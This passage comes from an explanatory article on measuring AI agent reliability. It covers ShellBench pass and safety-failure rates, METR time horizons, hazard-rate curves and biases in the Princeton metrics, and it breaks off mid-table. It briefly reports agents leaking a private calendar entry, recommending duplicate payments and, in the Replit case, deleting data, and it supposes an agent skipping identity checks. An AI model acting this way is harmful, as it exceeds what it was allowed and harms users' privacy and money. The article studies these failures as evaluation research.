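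The researchers ran each model in five scaffolds: OpenClaw, Pi, Hermes, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They omitted one pairing, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Hermes, leaving 59 combinations of model and scaffold. In each combination, the model attempted every task nine times, three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 runs.

A language model graded 90 of the tasks against lists of specific criteria, and code tests graded the other 10. The lists contain 340 correctness criteria and 381 safety criteria, and a run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

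Because of this all-or-nothing rule, the pass rates often understate the quality of the work. In one task, the agent had to pick a restaurant for four friends with allergies, a budget and little time, and name the files that determined the choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name all the required files.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate:

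| | Single attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Average of all 59 combinations | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |

If GPT-6 Astra had the same 62.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed at least once in three attempts on 95% of tasks and all three times on 24%. Its failures are therefore concentrated on certain tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6's were in MacAgentBench. Even so, GPT-6 Astra, the top model on ShellBench, gave mixed results under identical conditions on 26.3% of the sets of three attempts. These figures give an outcome consistency of 0.77, or about 0.65 after correction for the small number of attempts. That is close to the Princeton agents' corrected median of 0.63, but the tasks are different, so the comparison is weak evidence about progress.

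### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

Unlike the Princeton researchers, Koc and colleagues could separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Average pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across scaffolds. Among the 11 models that ran in every scaffold, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in pass rates and the choice of scaffold for 0.36%. The other 4.0% came from particular pairings of model and scaffold and from chance.

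The result depends heavily on which models are compared, because including weak models increases the differences between models. Among the five best, the model accounted for 65.6% of the variation and the scaffold for 16.5%. The top three, GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, were only 1.1 percentage points apart on average, while GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was 65.3% in Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. Someone choosing among these three should therefore pay at least as much attention to the scaffold as to the model.

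All three OpenAI models did worst in Claude Code, where they made about two and a half times as many tool calls as their average across the scaffolds. The models probably fit that scaffold poorly, but each scaffold has its own prompt, tools and software, and the experiment can't show which of these was responsible.

The scaffold ranking is fragile. OpenClaw, which Koc and several co-authors help maintain, came first, just ahead of Pi. When the researchers dropped the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first and OpenClaw fell to fourth.

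More reasoning effort raised the pass rate of 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 19.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The pass rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell by 4.1 points.

### Correct work that breaks a safety rule

Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of all runs. Even among the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion. In the clinic task, for example, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a suitable appointment, but the agent fails if it mentions that entry in its reply to the clinic.

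Safety followed the pass rate only loosely:

| Model | Pass rate | Safety failures, all runs | Safety failures, correct runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 24.4% | 20.7% |
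| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 20.6% | 7.9% |

Gemini 4 Carbon comes close to the leaders on pass rate but has safety failures about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro passes far fewer tasks than Gemini 4 Carbon but breaks fewer safety rules. The last column calls for some caution, because weaker models probably pass only the easier tasks, which may offer fewer chances to do harm.

The scaffold had little effect on safety, accounting for 4.7% of the variation in safety failures, compared with 75.5% for the model. Claude Code had the highest failure rate, 17.5%, and Codex the lowest, 14.5%, but much of that gap came from runs that left no files at all. These runs failed every criterion, including the safety ones, even though an agent that produces nothing has probably done nothing dangerous. Without them, the two scaffolds were 0.5 percentage points apart, a difference that could be due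 to chance.

Other safety failures were omissions too. In the 20 tasks that the researchers plan to publish, the safety criterion that agents failed most often required a plan for collecting a child from school. Agents failed it in 422 of 531 attempts (79.5%), and an answer that never mentioned the child would fail. Koc and colleagues judge that an answer would also fail five more of the ten most-failed criteria in that group if it didn't mention the relevant issue, so the safety results partly measure completeness.

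Others could cost money. In the freight task, 214 of 531 attempts (40.3%) recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. A person who reads the recommendation can still stop the payment, whereas the Replit assistant had already deleted the data. ShellBench records every safety failure as the same yes-or-no result, and Koc and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to measure harm. The 15.7% therefore measures compliance but not the severity of harm. It also can't be compared directly with the Princeton agents' typical 6%, because the rules are different.

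### How far to trust ShellBench's judge

GPT-6.1 Sol graded the models' work on the 90 tasks, including its own. To check its grading, Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of individual criteria without seeing its verdicts. Its verdicts matched theirs on 250 of 278 decisions (89.9%). Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75.

The judge's passes were more reliable than its fails. People confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes and 10 of 17 fails. The seven overturned safety fails don't by themselves show that ShellBench greatly overstates the number of safety failures, because people also overturned three safety passes, which are failures the judge missed.

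That conclusion leaves out the failures the judge missed. The judge gave a pass on 94% of individual safety criteria, so even a small error rate among the passes can mean many missed failures. If the sample is typical, then among 100 safety verdicts, people would overturn about 2.5 of the six fails and 3.4 of the 94 passes. The corrected failure rate would be about 7%, close to the judge's 6%, but the judge would have missed about half of the real failures. These estimates rest on very few decisions (three overturned passes and 17 fails), so the true rate could be well above or below 7%.

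Verdicts on whole runs are probably less dependable than verdicts on single criteria, because one wrong fail is enough to reject a run. Koc and colleagues did not have people grade complete runs. They did have the judge repeatedly grade 40 unchanged submissions, and six received both a pass and a fail. Some of the inconsistency that ShellBench attributes to agents therefore comes from the judge.

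## How does reliability change as tasks get longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 0.90, so a small improvement in per-step accuracy makes a large difference over a long task.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Errors that share a cause are not independent. Suppose an agent misunderstands 1% of its 100-step tasks and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no mistakes on the others. It gets 99% of all steps right and completes 99% of the tasks, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent.

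An agent is less able to catch another's mistakes when both fail for the same reasons. If two agents each fail on 10% of tasks, multiplying those rates gives a 1% chance that both fail, but the true figure could be as high as 10% if they fail on the same tasks. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they conclude that multiplying the agents' reliabilities is invalid for such teams.

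The other assumption, that any error ruins the task, doesn't hold when an agent can notice and fix its errors. If 1% of steps go wrong and the agent fixes nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A coding agent can often do this by running tests, but some errors can't be fixed, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

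### Survival curves and hazard rates

Reliability engineers describe failure over time with a survival function, S(t), which is the probability that a system has not failed by time t. The hazard rate, h(t), is the rate of failure at time t among the systems that have lasted until then:

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

S′(t) is the slope of the survival function. The hazard rate rises over time for a car part that wears out, falls if the weakest units break early, and stays constant for a radioactive atom, which is as likely to decay in the next minute as in any other.

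Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents also fail at a constant rate. Time in his model means the time a person would need for the task, not how long the agent runs. If the constant rate is r, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

S(t) = e^(−rt)

An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Setting S(t) equal to p and solving for t gives −ln(p) / r. The rate cancels out when one horizon is divided by another:

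- 80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322
- 99% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 = 0.0145, or about 1/69

The 50% horizon therefore works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The same agent would complete 80% of 19-minute tasks and 99% of 52-second tasks.

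Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. His evidence was suggestive at best. He drew exponential curves through published success rates for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the more complicated curves already drawn. He did not run a formal test but said that someone should.

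People did not follow the same pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would therefore predict a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes, or that the curve mixes people of different ability.

### How METR estimates time horizons

The success rates came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results.

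For each agent, METR fits a logistic regression, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

p is the chance of success on tasks that take a person t minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β measures how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. At the 50% horizon, the left side is 0, so log₂(t) = α/β. At the 80% horizon, the odds are 4 to 1, so log₂(t) = (α − ln 4)/β. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 2^(−ln 4/β), which depends only on β. METR reads both horizons off the same curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement.

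The human task times are also an imperfect basis for time horizons. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks in its current suite and used expert estimates for those. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly increases with length among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agent's 80% and 50% horizons can also be far apart, because its success rate changes little across this range.

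### Does the constant rate fit?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered the ratio, 0.25, close enough to 0.322 given the noise.

Later models have ratios scattered around the same value. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) estimates slopes from METR's original suite that imply ratios of 0.27 for OpenAI's o3, 0.29 for GPT-5, and less than 0.25 for three other leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts its 80% horizon on METR's chart at about 4 hours, so its ratio is at most about 0.25.

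These ratios tend to imply a shorter 80% horizon than the constant rate predicts, but the estimates for the best models are very uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that even METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the suite could do little to establish its upper limit.

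Hamilton (2026), in a blog post, ran the kind of test that Ord had asked for. He fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change with task length:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets the overall hazard rate. As a task goes on, the rate stays constant if κ = 1, rises if κ is larger and falls if κ is smaller. Every model had a κ below 1, with most leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had a κ of about 0.37. These results led Ord to withdraw his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). If the hazard rate does fall, agents do better than his first model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

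The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs very high reliability. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve can both pass through these two points exactly, but they diverge beyond them:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
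| METR's logistic curve (β = 0.69) | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Weibull curve (κ = 0.82) | 15 minutes | 20 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

The gap was much larger in Hamilton's actual fits, where Ord notes that the Weibull curve put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate. The data don't show which curve is right, because each fitted better for seven of the 14 models. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", and much useful work needs at least 99% reliability.

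METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that broken tasks would distort the result. If 2% of the tasks rejected correct solutions, for example, no agent could reach 99% at any length. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers the missing figures the main weakness of the exercise. He argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliable performance.

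### Do agents really become safer as they go?

METR compares success rates across tasks that differ in difficulty as well as length. It doesn't measure how often agents that get through the first hour of a two-hour task go on to finish it, so the lower success rates on longer tasks don't show how reliability changes during a single task.

An agent's hazard rate can appear to fall as tasks get longer even if it stays constant during each task. Suppose the agent's half-life is 15 minutes on half of its tasks and 4 hours on the rest. Its average success rate would be 45% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard rate would predict a drop from 45% to 20%. The hazard rate appears to fall because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

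Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proves that it applies to the curves in question. A Weibull fit with κ below 1 is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Hamilton's result therefore can't establish that agents get more dependable as a task goes on, and the evidence behind Ord's change of mind was weaker than it seemed.

Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard rate changes within tasks. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 36%, the same as the chance that a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. These chances are equal for any mixture of constant hazard rates, because running a task twice doubles the exposure to failure just as doubling its length does. If the hazard rate fell within tasks, a single run of a task twice as long would be more likely to succeed than the two shorter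 runs are to both succeed. If it rose, the single run would be less likely to succeed.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. The typical match on the newer suite was a task only about 1.6 times as long, which points towards a rising rate. A shared server problem could create the same impression by making runs launched together fail together, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. The evidence for a rising rate held for all five leading models on the original suite and for three of the five that could be tested on the newer one.

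The finding is fragile, however. When Zhao kept only the tasks in the newer suite for which METR had measured human times, none of the ten leading models showed a clearly rising rate. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and coding, although Zhao checked the work. Even if the result is right, it may mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs, rather than that errors compound within a task.

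Recording when each run fails would be more direct. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for episodes of up to 20 steps, in which an agent fails by making a "claim" that ends the episode. The researchers estimate the chance of failure at each step among the agents still running. For work like METR's, Zhao recommends testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths.

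### Repeatable failures and random ones

Repeated runs also show how much of an agent's failure on long tasks is random. If it has a chance p of solving a task, its failure rate splits into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (1 − p)² is the chance that two runs both fail, and p(1 − p) is the chance that the first fails but the second succeeds. Statisticians call the repeatable part squared bias and the random part variance.

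METR's data on GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of how often a second run would succeed after a failure. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. If each task in the mixed group has a 50% chance of success, the chance that one run fails and the next succeeds is 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.083 across all these tasks. Dividing by the overall failure rate of 0.5 shows that a second run would succeed after only about one failure in six.

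If all tasks of that length had been equally difficult, a second run would have succeeded half the time. Most of GPT-5's failures near its horizon therefore come from particular tasks it can't do, rather than from random slips that add up. The 99%-per-step calculation describes such failures poorly. According to Nguyen and Fithian, whom Zhao cites, an agent's runs of a task all had the same result in 83% of cases across METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

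Mixed results still matter to a user who needs success every time. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026), which found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon would therefore succeed four times in a row half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes.

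The Princeton study offers only limited evidence on length. GAIA's levels run from simple lookups to work that coordinates several tools, so harder tasks differ in kind as well as length. Besides the uneven pattern in consistency described earlier, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and discrimination both got modestly worse on harder tasks, with large differences between models. Confidence scores may therefore be least helpful on harder tasks, where users need them most.

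### Are the 80% horizons catching up?

The 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the larger task suite introduced in January 2026, and most of the new values fell within the earlier confidence intervals. METR still describes the two trends as very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them.

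Equal growth rates mean that the ratio between the horizons stays roughly constant, so the slope β has changed little. The growth rates agree partly because both horizons come from the same curve. Nguyen and Fithian's baseline, which METR also tested, gives every agent the same β. It predicts results better than METR's original version, but it forces the two trends to match exactly. Testing whether reliability is improving faster than ability therefore requires a version with a separate β for each agent.

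At a quarter of the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is always two doublings behind it. That was a delay of 14 months when horizons doubled every seven months, and it would be about seven months at the latest reported rate. The difference in working time keeps growing, though, from about 45 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 12 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The latest rate comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These second-hand figures presumably refer to the 50% horizon.

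The fast growth applies to tasks where a program can check the answer. The update also includes work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

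### Shorter horizons in real work

Naam argues that horizons are far shorter in the everyday work of AI companies. Using figures published by OpenAI and Google, he puts the 80% horizon for their internal tasks at about 16 minutes and 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. He also extrapolated METR's 80% horizons to newer models from their scores on a general capability index, and the results were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

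Some of the gap comes from how the two sides measure time. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would cut the gaps to about three and four times. The gaps also rest on an extrapolation rather than on METR's measurements of those models.

The rest is plausible, because METR's tasks are unusually tidy. They come with clear instructions, and very few of them penalise a single mistake, as Witkin emphasises in *Against the METR graph*. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

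An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with task length. An agent with a constant hazard rate and a 50% horizon of 120 minutes has an 80% horizon of 39 minutes. If 15% of its requests, whatever their length, are too unclear for anyone to fulfil, its 50% horizon drops to 92 minutes and its 80% horizon to about 10. A company that sees a short 80% horizon in its own records should therefore first check how often the agent fails on the shortest tasks. If those failures are common, clearer requests and working tools may extend the horizon more than a model that is better at long tasks.

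## Do these metrics measure anything other than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues describe their twelve metrics as "independent of raw accuracy". This is true in the sense that accuracy alone doesn't determine an agent's score on any of them, but several of the scores still rise and fall with accuracy. Some of the formulas contain accuracy, so an agent can score higher on reliability just by solving more tasks.

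### The redundancy objection

Measuring reliability is expensive because researchers have to run every task many times and under several conditions. That money is wasted if accurate models are reliable anyway. A model that always solves every task gets the same result on every run, and 100% confidence in each of its answers would be justified.

Rabanser and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They compare it to the fairness argument that a classifier that never makes an error can't make more errors about one group of people than another. They reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy. Current models are far from that on realistic agent tasks, and researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can behave very differently, as the steady and erratic agents do.

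For some metrics, the objection is weaker than it looks. An agent that solves every task as written may still fail the same tasks when someone rewords them. On τ-bench, an agent could skip every identity check and still have an accuracy of 100%, with a compliance of 0. But the reply understates the objection for calibration and outcome consistency, because accuracy affects those scores even when it is well below 100%.

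### How accuracy raises the confidence scores

If an agent reports 100% confidence on every task, its calibration score and its Brier-based score both equal its accuracy, A. Its average confidence is 1 and its success rate is A, so its expected calibration error is 1 − A and its calibration score is A. Its squared error is 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its Brier score is also 1 − A and its Brier-based score is A.

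If a new version of this agent solves 80% of tasks instead of 30%, both scores rise from 0.30 to 0.80, although the agent is no better at recognising its failures. Only the AUROC is unchanged, at 0.5. The Brier-based score makes up a third of the overall reliability score, so the overall score rises by 0.5/3 = 0.17, nearly as much as the 0.18 gap between the first and last agents on Princeton University's tracker.

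The three most accurate agents on the tracker come close to this case. They solve 79% to 80% of their tasks and have Brier-based scores of 0.80 or 0.81. They would have scored 0.79 or 0.80 by claiming certainty every time, so their confidence figures added only about 0.01. An agent that solves 46.7% of its tasks scores 0.74, which is 0.27 more than it would have scored by always claiming certainty.

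Weather forecasters deal with this problem by using a skill score. Here it compares the agent's forecasts with the constant forecast described earlier, which always equals the agent's accuracy:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (A(1 − A))

A skill of 0 means that the agent does no better than that forecast. The most accurate agent has a skill of about −0.19, and the agent with an accuracy of 46.7% has about −0.04. Both do worse than that forecast, but the second agent does less badly, even though its Brier-based score is lower.

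### How accuracy limits outcome consistency

If an agent has the same chance p of solving every task, its true outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². This rises from 0.64 at p = 90% to 0.96 at p = 99% because the agent fails less often, even though its failures are as random as before.

Real agents find some tasks easier than others. If V is the variance of an agent's chances of success across tasks, its true consistency is:

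consistency = (2A − 1)² + 4V

The first term depends only on accuracy and sets a minimum, because V can't be negative. The maximum is always 1, which an agent reaches if it solves some tasks every time and fails the rest every time.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

An agent's accuracy limits how low its consistency score can be. At 60% accuracy, the score can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, but at 90% it must be at least 0.64. The same minimum applies to an agent that solves only 10% of its tasks.

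A simple adjustment removes this effect. V can't exceed A(1 − A), so dividing V by that maximum gives a score that runs from 0 for an erratic agent to 1 for a steady one, whatever their accuracy:

adjusted consistency = (consistency − (2A − 1)²) / (4A(1 − A))

The two agents on the tracker that solve 16.7% and 79.1% of their tasks have nearly equal outcome consistency. The adjustment separates them, giving scores of about 0.55 and 0.64 after correction for the small number of runs.

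Across all 15 agents, the adjusted scores range from about 0.44 to 0.76, and their correlation with accuracy is 0.64, compared with 0.43 for the original scores. More accurate agents therefore seem to be more repeatable, and the published metric partly hides this by favouring weak agents. That casts some doubt on the Princeton finding that small models are often as consistent as large ones. The adjustment is approximate here because the tracker combines two benchmarks, and any difference in accuracy between them counts as a difference between tasks.

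### Accuracy and reliability across 15 agents

The tracker doesn't list correlations, but anyone can calculate them from its rounded figures. Accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean that the agents lie exactly on a rising straight line. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 84% of the variation in the overall score (0.92² ≈ 0.84). The individual metrics vary far more:

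| Metric | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brier-based score | 0.93 |
| Calibration | 0.91 |
| Compliance | 0.83 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.53 |
| Robustness to new formats | 0.52 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |
| Resource consistency | 0.41 |
| Harm severity | 0.28 |
| Trajectory consistency, order of actions | 0.26 |
| Trajectory consistency, mix of actions | 0.16 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.12 |
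| Robustness to faults | 0.05 |

The Brier-based score and calibration are the most closely tied to accuracy, as their formulas would suggest. Compliance is probably next, because breaking some of the rules can also mean failing the task. On GAIA, one rule forbids an agent to state false information as fact, so a confident wrong answer can count as both a failed task and a violation. On τ-bench, a refund for the wrong amount can also count as both.

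The overall reliability score correlates closely with accuracy mainly because of its predictability component, which is based on the Brier score. Consistency, robustness and predictability have equal weights, but the agents differ much more on predictability (0.43 to 0.84) than on consistency (0.69 to 0.84) or robustness (0.84 to 0.99). Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the covariance between overall reliability and accuracy. Averaging only consistency and robustness lowers the correlation with accuracy from 0.92 to 0.55.

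A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a website for open reviews of research papers, asked for this kind of analysis out of concern that the overall score might count the same property twice, for example if consistent models also tend to be well calibrated. In the tracker's figures, the correlation is 0.42 between consistency and predictability, 0.29 between predictability and robustness, and 0.17 between consistency and robustness. These three dimensions overlap only modestly, and the overlap between predictability and accuracy is a larger problem.

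The reviewer also objected that equal weights can't suit every use, since a bank cares more about harm than about variable costs. Rabanser and colleagues agree that users may need different weights and advise them to look at the individual metrics. But choosing weights is hard, because a dimension on which agents differ widely will dominate the ranking even if its weight is no larger than the others.

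Low correlations among only 15 agents are weak evidence that these metrics are independent of accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between accuracy and robustness to rewording runs from about −0.42 to 0.60, and the agents aren't independent samples because they include successive models from the same three companies. Many of the scores for robustness to faults are perfect, which leaves little variation to correlate with accuracy. High correlations don't prove that a metric is redundant, since developers may improve several properties at the same time.

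### Three agents near 50% accuracy

Comparing agents with similar accuracy avoids much of this difficulty. Three on the tracker solve about half of their tasks:

| Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.3% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 49.9% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The most accurate of the three agents has the lowest overall reliability. Its robustness ratio for reworded requests is 0.76, compared with 0.96 for the agent at the top of the table. Rewording would cut its accuracy from 52.8% to about 40%, while the other agent's would fall only from 50.3% to about 48%.

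The agent at the top of the table has the lowest outcome consistency of all 15, at 0.55, while the most accurate of the three scores 0.73. A company whose customers phrase requests in many ways might still prefer the first agent, but one that must treat identical requests identically might choose the more accurate one. Neither company could see these differences from accuracy alone, and the overall score wouldn't show the difference in consistency.

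*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of agents on tasks of different lengths, contains a similar comparison. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B, two open models, solved 74.7% and 75.8% of short tasks. On the longest tasks, Llama solved 54.5%, 20 percentage points more than Qwen. GLM-4.5 Air led on short tasks with 94.9% but fell to fourth on the longest, with 66.7%.

These results are a good reason not to choose an agent for long jobs by its score on short ones. They are weaker evidence that reliability is separate from accuracy, because the study compares accuracy on one set of tasks with accuracy on another. The Princeton comparison is more direct because it changes only the wording of the tasks, but three agents are too few to establish how often such differences occur.

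### Is the difference due to the model, the tasks or the scaffold?

Even a clear difference between two agents may depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. If one agent is better at spreadsheets and another at web searches, the first will win on a benchmark with many spreadsheets and lose on one with few. Statisticians call this an interaction between agent and task.

Variance-component analysis estimates how much of the variation in results comes from each source, including interactions. Pan and colleagues recommend it for checking whether an apparent difference between agents comes from an interaction with the tasks, and cite a 2026 paper by Srinivasan on using it to choose the size of an evaluation. They add that rankings can also change with the difficulty of the tasks, the software and the judge, so a failure rate depends on the version of the test as well as the model.

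Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the method to 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks, including GAIA and τ-bench's airline tasks. The data covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and the researchers counted each level of reasoning effort as a separate model. By "reliability" they mean whether a ranking would stay the same with new tasks or scaffolds, not whether an agent behaves dependably. For one benchmark, they define it as:

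ranking reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, MT the variance due to models suiting particular tasks, MS the variance due to models suiting particular scaffolds, and R the remaining variance. The number of tasks is t and the number of scaffolds is s. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain t, but not MS/s. If the results depend heavily on which scaffold a model runs in, adding tasks alone will not produce a dependable ranking of the models themselves.

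Hardy and colleagues found this problem on most of the benchmarks. The reliability of the rankings was 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. Adding an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the figures for models alone by at most 0.097.

With Hardy and colleagues' average estimates across all nine benchmarks, the multi-benchmark version of the formula gives a ranking reliability of about 0.44 for one benchmark, one scaffold and 50 tasks. Unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.46, while a second scaffold would raise it to 0.53. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise it to 0.75.

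Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark. They acknowledge that other scaffolds could produce qualitatively different results, and they plan to test Claude Code and Codex.

How much the choice of scaffold matters is disputed. Hardy and colleagues estimate that scaffolds differ about as much as models do, but in ShellBench the choice of scaffold had almost no effect on average pass rates. This may be because Hardy and colleagues' data usually pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the particular benchmark, while ShellBench compared five general-purpose ones. Hardy and colleagues' estimates are also uncertain, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, agreement across scaffolds on which models are best was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577).

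Neither study can show whether inconsistency between runs comes from the model or the scaffold. Most combinations of model and scaffold in Hardy and colleagues' data ran only once on each task, so the analysis can't separate random variation from the effect of a particular combination of model, task and scaffold. The Princeton data have five runs per task but only one scaffold. ShellBench's data could help answer the question because they include three runs of each model per setting, in up to five scaffolds.

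Variance-component analysis doesn't remove the influence of accuracy either. *NetConfArena* (2026) tests agents on configuring computer networks and uses templates to generate several versions of each task. On some templates, an agent's scores didn't vary at all, but in many of these cases the scores were all 0 or all 1. Tasks that are far too hard or far too easy for an agent can't show whether it behaves consistently, so researchers need tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

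### How faulty answer keys distort the metrics

Errors in a benchmark affect some reliability metrics more than others, and they can even improve a score. Suppose that half of the 24 faulty tasks that Cuadron and colleagues found among τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, or 24% of the total, reject correct work. Suppose also that an agent has an 80% chance of doing each task correctly, always reports a confidence of 0.80, and drops to 72% when someone rewords the request:

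| | Correct answer keys | 24% of tasks reject correct work |
|---|---|---|
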